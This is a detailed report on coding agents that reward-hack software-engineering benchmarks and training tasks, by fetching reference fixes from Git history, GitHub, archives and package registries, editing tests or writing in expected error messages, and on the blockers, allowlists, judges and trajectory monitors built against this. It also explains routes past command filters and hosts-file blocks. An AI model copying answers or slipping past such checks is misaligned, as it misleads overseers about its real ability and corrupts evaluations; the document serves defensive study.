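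The Git history may also not have contained the fix. If Song and colleagues used the repaired SWE-bench images, searching the history could only waste turns, however skilled the agent was. They describe the agent as using `git log` and `git show` to retrieve the fix from the network, but both commands normally read the copy of the repository on disk, so an open network would not have helped the agent find the fix with them.

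The idea that practice matters has better support. The number of attempts that searched for the fix fell from 51 after imitation training to 28 after reinforcement learning, during which the two commands returned only an error message. The small model would predict this drop, because a blocked search uses a turn and gains nothing, so *c* falls slightly below *h* and copying declines.

In Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues tested models in open containers and found that Qwen3.5-9B exploited the leaks much less than a 27-billion-parameter model. They attribute the difference to the larger model's stronger reasoning. But their 9-billion-parameter training run shows that a model of that size can learn to search past the base commit in nearly every rollout if searching helps it earn reward during training.

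SWE-Master's comparison includes only models trained with the commands blocked. Measuring the block's effect would also have required training the same model with the commands allowed, then testing both versions in containers that still held the fix. Other teams ran tests in sealed containers in autumn 2026, but those tests measure whether a model keeps searching when there is nothing to find.

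## February to May 2026: agents fetch the fix from the internet

In the first half of 2026, two companies reported that agents in containers with a cleaned Git history tried to download the reference fix from the internet instead. Alibaba's Qwen team saw the behaviour develop during reinforcement learning, and Poolside found it while testing a model still in training.

### Reconnecting to GitHub

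The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter coding model whose weights anyone can download. The Qwen team trained several specialist models, including one for software engineering, and then trained a single model to imitate them. The team trained the software engineering specialist with reinforcement learning on bugs from public datasets and from its own collection of GitHub pull requests.

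The team knew about the leak in the SWE-bench images, so it removed remotes, branches and tags from its containers. Later in training, agents turned to the network instead. Some tried to reconnect the local repository to GitHub with `git remote add`, and others tried to download the history with `git clone`, `curl` or similar tools. In the date library example, an agent at commit B can get C and D back by adding the project's address as a remote and running `git fetch`.

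When the team trained the agent without further defences, it learned to retrieve the fix as it became more capable. The team believed nobody had reported this before. CAISI had caught o3 downloading newer code from GitHub in 2025, but it was testing finished models. The new finding was that a model could learn the behaviour during training, in containers its builders had already tried to clean.

The behaviour may have appeared late because the agents' skill grew over time, or because copying spreads slowly while few rollouts try it, as in the small model. Both explanations could be true.

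It is also unclear whether the containers still held future commits. In one place the team lists only remotes, branches and tags as removed, but in another it says that future commits were removed too. If the team removed only the references, some agents may have recovered the fix locally, though the team's examples all involve the network.

### A rule that checks each command

The Qwen team kept the internet connection because agents need it to set up their environment, read documentation and install packages. The harness checks the text of each tool call before running it. If the text contains both a repository link, such as `github.com/` followed by a project name, and a network keyword, such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, the harness blocks the call and notifies the agent that the action is prohibited.

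Song and colleagues had blocked `git log` and `git show` regardless of their target. The Qwen rule depends on the destination as well as the program, so an agent can still read the project's Git history or use `curl` to fetch a documentation page. The rule blocks `git clone` with the date library's GitHub address but not `pip download` with a later release number, because the `pip` command contains neither a repository link nor one of the rule's keywords.

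A few lines of Python can also download a file without naming any of the three programs. If the rule also matches `git` inside longer words, any GitHub link triggers it by itself, because "github" contains those letters. If `git` must be a separate word, the Python download goes through. The agent could also save the address to a file in one call and use it in the next, so that neither call contains both parts.

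Agents soon used some of these routes in practice. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, reports that agents downloaded source code with `pip` and Python's networking library `urllib`, as well as with `curl` and `wget`. The Qwen team gives its links and keywords as examples, so its full lists may be longer, but a rule based on such lists can only match commands that someone has anticipated.

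The refusal message tells the agent that the action is forbidden, so the agent has no reason to mistake the failure for a broken connection and keep retrying. But the Qwen team does not describe any reduction in reward for a refused call. If an agent is blocked, finds another route to the fix and passes the tests, training reinforces that other route. *Avalon-M1* later reported a similar shift, in which agents moved to the network when the Git route was closed.

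### What changed with the blocker

With the blocker in place, the average number of turns rose from 50 to 130 during training. A turn is one response from the model, usually a tool call, followed by the harness's reply. The Qwen team interprets the increase as a sign of a new ability to work on long tasks.

That is plausible, since finding a published patch takes few steps and diagnosing a bug can take many. The reward also penalised rollouts that ran past the turn limit, so the model had no direct incentive to take longer. But refused calls also count as turns. The team does not report turn counts for the run without the blocker, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from blocking.

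The team's strongest claim is that the improved blocker "effectively eliminated" reward hacking. It bases this on manual inspection of trajectories, but does not say how many it inspected, how it chose them or how common the behaviour was before. A small sample could easily miss rare behaviour. If agents downloaded the fix as often as in LEGO-RL (1.9% of cases), someone who read 100 randomly chosen trajectories would have about a 15% chance of seeing no downloads. A reviewer looking for GitHub addresses could also mistake a `pip download` for ordinary package work.

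By June the Qwen team no longer treated its command blocker as enough. In *The Verification Horizon*, it wrote that agents could still pass the tests by using shortcuts after it had removed the known leaks. It also disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. This does not prove that the blocker had failed.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says the team again removed remotes, branches and tags when comparing the finished model with its competitors, but it does not mention using the blocker. If the agents had a network connection and no blocker, any of the models' scores could include downloaded fixes.

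### A 20-point rise over a weekend

Poolside published its account on 11 May 2026. It had been testing Laguna M.1, a model with about 226 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Pro during training. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. On a Monday morning the team found that the score had risen by about 20 points over the weekend, to about 64%. That would have put Laguna M.1 at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team suspected reward hacking.

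The cause was Git history left in the task containers. In one example, an agent working on Ansible, a tool for managing servers, wrote that it would look for a reference implementation. It searched the commits on every branch and tag for the function name `ensure_type`, then listed the files changed by the most relevant commit and printed the whole patch.

Someone had reported this leak on SWE-bench Pro's GitHub page the year before. Poolside's team also found it in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code for building the SWE-PolyBench containers, although the published SWE-PolyBench images were clean. SWE-bench Multilingual leaked less because its builders had removed the other branches and left only the tags. These differences may explain why only the SWE-bench Pro score jumped. SWE-bench Pro still had the full history, whereas the SWE-bench team had already repaired the images for SWE-bench Verified.

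The team removed the later history and sent repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the released model solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Pro in the repaired containers, averaged over four runs. That is about 15 points, or 108 tasks, below the weekend score. The difference only roughly indicates how much copying had raised the score, because the released model had different weights from the version tested that weekend.

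The leak in the test containers explains how the agent could copy fixes, but not why it began to copy so much more over one weekend. The obvious explanation would be that training rewarded similar searches. Poolside made many of its training tasks from commits in public repositories and graded them with hidden tests, so the fixes for those tasks were also public. But the company's post traces leaks only in the benchmarks, not in the training tasks.

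### From GitHub to archives and package registries

After the repair, the team read more trajectories and found agents looking for the same projects on GitHub. In a SWE-bench Verified task, an agent tried to clone Django into a temporary folder and search its commit messages for `ExpressionWrapper`, the part of the code it had to fix, but the command failed.

The team then tried blocking github.com. This worked well for the SWE-bench family, whose tasks come from public GitHub projects, but the programs that set up the agent and ran the tests also needed GitHub to install dependencies. The block also kept agents from reading the source code of libraries their project uses, which programmers often do and the team did not want to discourage.

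With GitHub blocked, agents searched for the fix in web archives, the code-hosting site Bitbucket and package registries (the public servers that tools such as `pip` download from). Some of these attempts failed.

Poolside illustrates this with an agent that tried to download version 4.3 of the astronomy library Astropy and read the file it was supposed to repair. This command failed too. The example is a weak one of solution retrieval, because the agent described 4.3 as a much older version, from before the recent changes. If that was right, the file predated the base commit, and reading it was much like reading an old commit. The file could not contain the reference fix, though it could contain the answer if a later change had introduced the bug.

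Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks, most of which have no corresponding public pull request. For one task about path tracing, a method of producing realistic images, an agent found a small program called smallpt on its author's website. The program had inspired the task but was not its solution. Poolside's team did not consider this clear cheating, because finding a similar problem that someone has already solved is an important engineering skill.

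In a less ambiguous case on the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to extract the moves from a video of the text adventure game *Zork I*. The agent searched the web for the commands used in that playthrough, including on a site where players publish their fastest routes. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes finding solutions on the internet as the most common loophole. The benchmark's maintainers now give such attempts a reward of zero.

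### An instruction and a judge

Poolside's team did not want to cut off web access in its tests. Some tasks need it (the *Zork I* video has to come from YouTube), and searching the web is part of the work the tests are meant to measure. Instead, the team added an instruction to the SWE-bench Pro tasks that began "Do not cheat by using online solutions or hints specific to this task" and went on to forbid copying solutions from "other branches, tags or logs in the git project".

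On a version of the model especially prone to reward hacking, the instruction reduced the behaviour but did not end it. The team gives no figures and describes the test as early. It also notes that the effect depends on how well a model follows instructions, so the result may not hold for other models. Controlled tests of such instructions came later in the year.

Poolside argues that the instruction also makes it fair to penalise an agent that ignores it and looks for an existing fix. An agent told only to fix a bug might reasonably do this, as the pytest case showed.

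To measure the effect, the team needed to count violations, so it began building *judges*, language models that check a trajectory against a written list of forbidden behaviours. Early versions were good at flagging the kinds of reward hacking they were designed for, but did not reliably find new ones. The team had also not decided whether to count every attempt or only successful ones, which could change the results a great deal because both the Django and the Astropy commands failed.

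The team later ran a judge on all the evaluation runs behind the scores in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, also reviewed runs by hand, and found no significant reward hacking. This is better evidence than manual inspection alone because the judge covered every run. The evidence is weaker for web searches than for Git history, because the team had removed the later history from the containers but relied on the judge and reviewers to recognise solutions copied from the web.

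### Forbidden addresses and permitted ones

A *blocklist* stops an agent from reaching certain addresses, such as github.com, and leaves the rest of the internet open, while an *allowlist* lets it reach only the addresses listed. To use a blocklist, the builder has to know every place where a copy of the fix exists.

Nobody can list every place online where an agent might find a fix for a popular project. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that was looking for a Django fix and opened the change history of a ticket in Django's bug tracker. Django runs that tracker on its own website, so the agent could still have reached it if GitHub had been blocked.

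Omissions from a blocklist are also harder to notice than omissions from an allowlist. When an allowlist lacks a needed address, a legitimate command fails, and someone can notice the error and add the address. With a blocklist, the agent may use the missing address to copy the fix and pass the tests, which looks like success. During training, copying the fix also earns reward, so agents do it more and more. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, bases its blocking rules on observed hacks, so a route is blocked only after some rollouts have used it.

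How a builder enforces the list also matters. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it blocked five GitHub domains for its own tests. It used the hosts file, which a computer consults to turn a site's name into a numerical address. An agent can get around such a block by using the numerical address directly, or by editing the file if it has administrator rights. CAIS warns that more capable models may find ways past its defences.

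*Agent Lightning v1.0* moved the control outside the container. It used Kubernetes, the software that manages its containers, to block all outgoing connections except those to approved services. The rule applies whether the agent uses `curl`, `pip` or a Python script.

The table compares four controls, taking each as its builders describe it. "Open" means that the control does not close the route.

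| Route to the fix | Qwen-style rule on commands | Blocklist of GitHub domains | Allowlist that includes a package registry | No network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git clone` from GitHub | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Python script that reads a file from `raw.githubusercontent.com` | Open, unless the rule also covers that domain | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Ticket on the project's own website | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
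| `pip download` of a later release | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| Future commit left on the disk | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The `pip download` row shows the main weakness of an allowlist, which is that a single unsafe host can expose the fix. A package registry is among the first things a builder would want to permit, but it also distributes releases that contain the fix. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark in which agents upgrade software packages from one release to the next, blocked addresses belonging to both GitHub and PyPI, the main Python registry, and disabled web search and the commands for installing packages. This closes the most obvious routes, but it is still a blocklist, so any site the builders did not think of stays open.

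Cutting the network blocks every online route to the fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a training run on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in containers with no network connection. The guide calls this "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent with an unrestricted command line will also try dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues point out that cutting the network also doesn't help if the fix is already in the container.

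### What an offline agent cannot do

An agent without a network connection can't install a missing package or look up how an unfamiliar library works, so it may fail tasks it could otherwise have solved. If it trains only in containers without network access, it also gets no practice at either, although most programmers do both every day.

Some tests also need the network and can fail without it. Poolside's team found a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests depend on a page at w3.org, and eight others whose tests by default contact a public website for checking web requests. Liu and colleagues report that blocking access to both the Git history and the network made some of their evaluation tasks impossible to grade. In training, such a task can give a correct repair a reward of zero. *Avalon-M1* warns that false zeros depend on what the agent did, so they push the model in a particular direction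 instead of only adding noise.

Builders can avoid part of this loss by opening the network only while they prepare the container and while the tests run after the agent has stopped. They can also supply in advance what a task needs from the internet. Poolside's team stored its own copies of the external dependencies for seven Terminal-Bench tasks and ran a local substitute for the website used by those eight SWE-bench tasks. The team wanted to avoid failures when outside services were busy, but the same preparation would let more tasks run offline. Builders can do this for packages and test sites they can identify beforehand, but documentation is much harder to supply because what an agent needs to look up depends on how it approaches the bug.

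## May to July 2026: measuring how much of a benchmark score is copied

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because models had memorised the fixes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

Developers were moving to SWE-bench Pro, but its containers held each project's full Git history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark by a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI, cites two reports of this leak on the benchmark's GitHub page. They are issue 7, from 2025, and issue 93, "Git reward hacking in SWE-Bench Pro OSS", from 2026. The account that opened issue 93 appears to belong to Connor Adams, who co-wrote Poolside's post about its sudden jump in score.

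These reports showed that agents could copy fixes, but not how much of a typical score came from copying. Two companies, Datacurve and Cursor, tried to measure that in May and June.

### Datacurve's count

The start-up Datacurve released the coding benchmark *DeepSWE* in late May. To compare it with SWE-bench Pro, the company randomly chose 30 tasks from each and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved its task. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each passed by reading the reference fix from the Git history in more than 12% of the reviewed attempts. The Gemini models did so in about 1%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

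The copied attempts made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. A summary of a Datacurve talk by AI Engineer (2026) instead presents these percentages as rates of *attempts* to recover the fix, successful or not. VentureBeat's version fits the other numbers better. With about 90 reviewed attempts per model, 12% is roughly 11 attempts. That would be 18% of 61 passes or 25% of 44, both plausible totals.

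The samples are small, and three attempts at the same task are not independent. Even if they were, a model that copied 3% of the time would have about a 6% chance of never copying in 90 attempts. The zero for the GPT models also covers only copying from Git history, and GPT-5.4 searched the web for the *Zork I* solution on Terminal-Bench. Still, Datacurve used the same harness for every model, so the gap between Claude and GPT probably reflects a difference between the models.

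### Cursor's audit

In June, Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer, published a larger study, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Cursor used an agent it had built to audit 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which has the same number of public tasks. The model ran at "Max", its highest reasoning setting. The auditor read the task description and the full trajectory, but not the test result, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer.

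Among the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix. Jain also divides the behaviour by source:

- In 57% of trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word.
- In 9%, it found the later commit in the container's Git history and extracted the patch.

The 63% is a share of successful attempts, but Jain gives the web and Git figures as shares of all attempts, so those two need not add up to 63%. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the model's score of 87.1%, about 637 passed, and about 401 of those had retrieved the fix. About 417 attempts would then have retrieved it from the web and about 66 from Git, including some that failed and perhaps some that used both sources.

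The web mattered far more than the Git history, which is plausible for a benchmark made from popular public projects. AgentSeal, an audit of the same 731 tasks, found the reference fix exposed on the project's default branch for about 75% of them, and the code of the hidden tests in the original pull request for about 20%.

Jain's examples differ in how much work the agent still did. Composer 2.5 printed a future commit and then ran `git cherry-pick`, which applies an existing commit, so it didn't need to retype the patch. Opus 4.8 queried GitHub's API for the files a merged pull request had changed. The command shown kept only the file names, though the full response also contained the changes to each file. File names alone would be a hint, but according to Jain the agent then reproduced the fix.

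In two more extreme cases, agents found the hidden tests. One found a copy of SWE-bench on the web that showed both the tests and the reference fix. The other obtained the test files and wrote the error message the tests check for directly into its code. It did not need to copy the maintainers' fix, and its patch may have left the bug in place.

Jain reports no error rate for the auditor, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the auditor could not see the test result, so it could not count a pass as evidence of copying.

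### A container that reveals the bug is fixed

The software installed in a task's container can prompt an agent to look for the published fix. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual came from a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line program for processing JSON data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, as a programmer normally would, but it ran the copy of jq already installed in the container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the issue and began searching for the fix.

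This resembles the pytest case from 2025, in which Claude 4 Sonnet reasoned that later versions already contained the fix. In both cases the agent had good evidence that an answer existed, and nothing in Jain's description of the jq task suggests that the agent started out looking for a way to cheat. Removing future commits from the project folder would not have hidden the evidence in the jq task, because it came from a program installed elsewhere in the container.

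Jain notes that the model tried to look up the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. The 63% rate for Opus 4.8 could therefore differ under other conditions.

### Scores with the history and the web closed

Cursor then reran the tasks in a stricter harness. Before the agent started, the harness deleted the project's Git folder and created a new history with a single commit. It restored the original history for grading. It also blocked the network, except for a list of package registries.

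The table gives scores from the ordinary and the strict harness. "Max" and "xhigh" are settings for the amount of reasoning.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
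| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, all 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Jain lists scored lower in the strict harness. Chance does not explain that pattern, though it could explain a drop of three or four points for a single model, since the benchmark has only 300 tasks.

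The drops also changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of the 18 in the ordinary harness, ahead of every GPT configuration, but last in the strict one. Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth because its score barely fell.

### Why 63% copied did not mean a 63% lower score

Without access to the fix, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 103 tasks. If it could not have solved any of the 401 copied tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. If all 103 lost tasks were ones on which it had copied, and no earlier failure turned into a pass, it solved 298 of the 401 copied tasks, or about 74%, without the fix.

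Dan and colleagues report a similar result for an unnamed frontier model. It copied reference fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks, or about 68%.

Some solutions will fail in a second run even under the same conditions, so not all the losses come from losing access to the fix. But random variation should also turn some failures into passes. Dan and colleagues cite *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, another repair of the benchmark. After its builders blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Variation between runs cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

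A model can copy often even if its score depends little on copying, so a small drop in score is not evidence that it rarely copies. Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 had copied about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Pro, but Cursor measured a drop of less than one point in the model's score on that benchmark. Opus 4.6 may have copied mostly where it could have solved the task anyway, or it may have copied less with Cursor's prompts.

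This weakens Jain's conclusion that reward hacking is far more common with newer, more sophisticated models. The score drops grew from Opus 4.6 to 4.8, so newer Claude models gained more from open access, but Jain describes a full audit only for Opus 4.8. Dan and colleagues later left the network open for Claude Opus 5 on their revised benchmark, and only 32 of 642 attempts contacted a site that hosts code, while 25 downloaded the task's own project. Their tasks and harness differed from Cursor's, so the comparison does not show that Opus 5 copies less, but copying does not have to increase with every new model.

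### What else the drop contains

The strict harness also blocked legitimate help, since agents could no longer read the project's earlier commits or look up documentation. Some tasks may have failed for that reason, in which case the drop in score overstates the effect of copying. But agents could still get the fix from a package registry, which would make the drop understate the effect. Jain calls the network control "best-effort" and the drop a proxy.

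Faulty tests are a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's judge found the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time. In one task, the original developer had reorganised a private helper function, and the tests imported a name that existed only in the reorganised code. An agent that solved the problem another way failed, although it would have passed by copying the developer's patch.

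Blocking web access therefore removes passes that no agent could have earned by solving the task itself. Part of Opus 4.8's 14-point loss probably comes from tasks like this. The strict score is a better measure of what the agent can do without the answer, but it is probably still too low because so many of the benchmark's tests are faulty, although memorised fixes raise it.

### Published scores and commercial interests

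Not every score that companies publish contains as much copying as Cursor found. Code Newsletter's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 4.8, ElevenLabs drops Dubbing v2* gives Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro as 69.2%, lower than even Cursor's strict result. Anthropic may have closed the leaks, or its harness and prompts may have produced lower scores. Epoch AI and Poolside closed leaks before publishing their scores.

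Composer 2.5 is a more doubtful case. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor launched the model on 18 May with a score of 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. This is close to the 79.15% Cursor later measured in the ordinary harness and about eight points above the strict score. Superconductor, another operator of coding agents, describes 12 contaminated runs in *Preventing agent cheating*, two from Composer 2.5 and ten from Grok 4.5.

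Jain acknowledges that Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro and says Cursor doesn't treat the ordinary score as reliable. Publishing this counts in the study's favour, but Cursor has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Jain recommends benchmarks built from non-public projects, and Cursor has its own, CursorBench. Private tasks keep the answers off the web, but outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair or suit Cursor's own model. Others can more easily repeat the before-and-after comparison on public tasks, and the similar result from Dan and colleagues makes it more credible.

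### New tasks with no published fix

DeepSWE deals with retrieval by using tasks that nobody had solved in public. People write a new problem for an existing open-source project, along with a reference solution and tests. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives an example from the programming language ABS, where the agent must extend the notation for selecting part of a list to also accept a step size. When Datacurve released the task, no pull request or later version of ABS contained its solution. The container also holds only a shallow copy of the project, with the base commit and no later history.

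This method should prevent memorisation as well as retrieval, at least for models trained before the benchmark came out. It also lets the builders write tests for the behaviour they asked for, instead of reusing tests that a developer wrote for a particular patch. Datacurve, which made DeepSWE, reports that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time, as judged by a language model instead of human reviewers.

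The main drawback is scale. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 projects, whereas the automated method behind Scale-SWE produced 100,000 from existing pull requests. With one attempt per task, a score of 70% on 113 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably distinguish between models with similar scores. Reinforcement learning needs far more tasks, and somebody has to invent a problem and write a solution and tests for each one.

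The selection is also narrower than everyday programming. It includes few tasks about locating bugs or reorganising code, and none in C++ or Java. All the projects are open source and have at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

DeepSWE's results cannot show how much copying inflated scores on SWE-bench Pro, because its tasks are much larger. Their reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, possibly because the new tasks were too hard for it. Cursor's comparison avoids this problem by using the same tasks under both conditions.

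The protection also weakens with time. Datacurve published the full dataset and all the agents' trajectories on GitHub so that others could check its work. An agent with internet access may now be able to find solutions there, and future models may see them in training. To keep answers unpublished, Datacurve would have to keep writing new tasks or stop publishing them. It has since added safeguards against recovering solutions from Git history in version 1.1, according to AI Engineer.

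### Choosing a checkpoint

Leaky benchmarks can affect training even when the training containers are clean. During a long run, developers save copies of the model's weights, called *checkpoints*, and use their benchmark scores to decide which one to release or train further. If the test containers include the answers, this selection favours checkpoints that copy.

In the simple model from the discussion of reinforcement learning, suppose copying works 95% of the time. One checkpoint copies in 10% of its attempts and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 63.5%. A later checkpoint copies in half its attempts and solves only 55% of the rest, but it scores 75%. A developer who looks only at the score will choose the later checkpoint, although it is worse at repairing code.

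Cursor's results contain a reversal of this kind, though between different companies' models. Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual by almost three points in the ordinary harness but lost by more than four in the strict one. If these had been two checkpoints of one model, a developer choosing by the ordinary score would have picked the one that was weaker without access to the answers.

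Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score does not change its weights, so it encourages copying less than rewarding it in every training step does. But developers also use benchmark scores to compare training data, reward rules and other settings. A setting that makes the agent search more can look like an improvement, and later runs then use it. Poolside noticed its leak because the score rose by 20 points over a weekend. A rise of two points would probably have looked like ordinary progress.

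The same problem affects teams that train a model to imitate successful trajectories. If a team selected Opus 4.8's trajectories from Cursor's audit only by whether they passed the tests, about 400 of the 637 examples would show Opus retrieving the published fix. A model trained on them would start reinforcement learning having already learned to search for the fix.

Jain does not say how Cursor chose the released version of Composer 2.5, so the model's large drop does not show that checkpoint selection caused its copying. A developer can avoid selecting for copying by choosing checkpoints based on their scores in closed containers. If the developer also runs the checkpoints in open containers, a growing gap between the two scores would be an early sign that the model is relying more on published answers. The developer would also have to read the trajectories, because copying fixes for tasks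 the model could have solved anyway would not widen the gap.

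## From June 2026: monitoring the agent's actions and correcting the reward

Hidden tests cannot distinguish a copied fix from one the agent worked out itself. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team describes how it tried to correct the reward during training with a *trajectory monitor*, a program or model that reads the record of each rollout and flags suspicious actions. The team lowered the reward when the agent looked up the answer.

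### Shortcuts in cleaned containers

Before building the monitor, the team ran an automated review of how one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, behaved on the training tasks in the cleaned containers. The team divided the shortcuts into two kinds. *Static-environment leakage* is an opportunity built into the environment, such as leftover Git history or tests that the agent can edit. *Policy-dependent shortcut access* is the agent's own search for the answer beyond normal debugging (the "policy" is the model in training). Qwen-Turbo passed 59.99% of its rollouts overall.

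| Kind | Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Points above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | Mining the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Built in | Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Built in | Changing the test program or its settings | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Built in | Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
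| Built in | Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Sought out | Retrieving the fix itself | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Sought out | Searching outside sources for details of the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |

In an example of retrieval, an agent was working on Cloudflare's plug-in for Terraform, a tool for managing servers. It identified the pull request containing the fix and requested the patch from `patch-diff.githubusercontent.com`. The Qwen team gave `github.com/` as an example of a link its earlier command blocker would catch, but this address does not contain that string. In an example of searching, an agent queried GitHub for the exact wording of its task.

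The team concludes that cleaning the containers reduced the advantage of the known leaks, but that cleaning alone can't stop an agent from seeking out the answer. These two problems overlap, because an agent also has to decide to search the Git history for a leaked fix, and it can download a patch only if the builder left the network open.

The pass rates do not show how much each behaviour helped, because agents may search more on harder tasks. Suppose that on the tasks where agents retrieved the fix, they would have passed only 30% without it. Retrieval then raised the pass rate on those tasks by 42 points, not 12. History mining could also have helped and still show a below-average pass rate, if agents turned to it when they were stuck.

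Comparing rollouts of the same task would remove much of this problem, and reinforcement learning already produces such rollouts. This comparison would still be imperfect, since one rollout can get stuck where another does not. But the team reports only averages over all tasks.

Some of the categories are also broad. In the example of changing tests, an agent wrote a new test file for a Django bug after noting that its instructions told it not to modify any tests. The retrieval category covers requesting a patch as well as using one, which may be why its pass rate is only 72%.

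### How the monitor works

The monitor extends the idea of the command blocker in two ways. It looks at the whole rollout instead of one command at a time, and it changes the reward. It works in five steps:

1. It logs the agent's commands, network connections and Git operations, the files it opened and edited, and its final patch.
2. It compares the log with a set of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the leak this may indicate and how to respond.
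3. If a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, such as opening the original pull request or querying the hash that identifies a particular commit, the training program applies a penalty.
4. After each stretch of training, the team samples recent rollouts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent searches them for new shortcuts.
5. The team adds recurring shortcuts to the pattern set and continues training with the updated monitor.

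The penalty is "token-level". Language models produce text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Ordinary GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, but a token-level penalty can reduce the reward for particular tokens, such as those in the command that downloaded the patch. The team does not say which tokens it penalised or by how much.

The command blocker's main weakness was that it covered only the routes somebody had anticipated. The periodic review addresses this because the reviewer also reads rollouts that did not trigger the monitor, so it can find a route that no pattern covers. Copying by that route earns the full reward until the reviewer finds it.

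### More clean passes, fewer passes in total

The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested both versions on three benchmarks. A *clean pass* is an attempt that passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a *hacked pass* is one that passes but triggers it. The last column of the table adds the two.

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
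|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
| Average | No | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Average | Yes | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

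On average, clean passes rose by about 20 percentage points while total passes fell by almost 8. The share of attempts that triggered the monitor, whether or not they passed, fell from 37.76% to 1.31%, which explains most of the rise in clean passes. Attempts that did not trigger the monitor were no more likely to pass with the monitored model (61.3%) than with the unmonitored model (64.6%).

That comparison may be unfair to the monitored model. If the unmonitored model copied mostly on hard tasks, its clean attempts were mostly on easier ones. But the clean-pass figures are unfair to the unmonitored model, because they count every hacked pass as a failure. Cursor's experiment suggested that Opus 4.8 could have solved about 74% of the tasks on which it had copied the fix. If the unmonitored Qwen-Turbo could have passed 54% of its flagged attempts without copying, its clean passes would have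 equalled the monitored model's.

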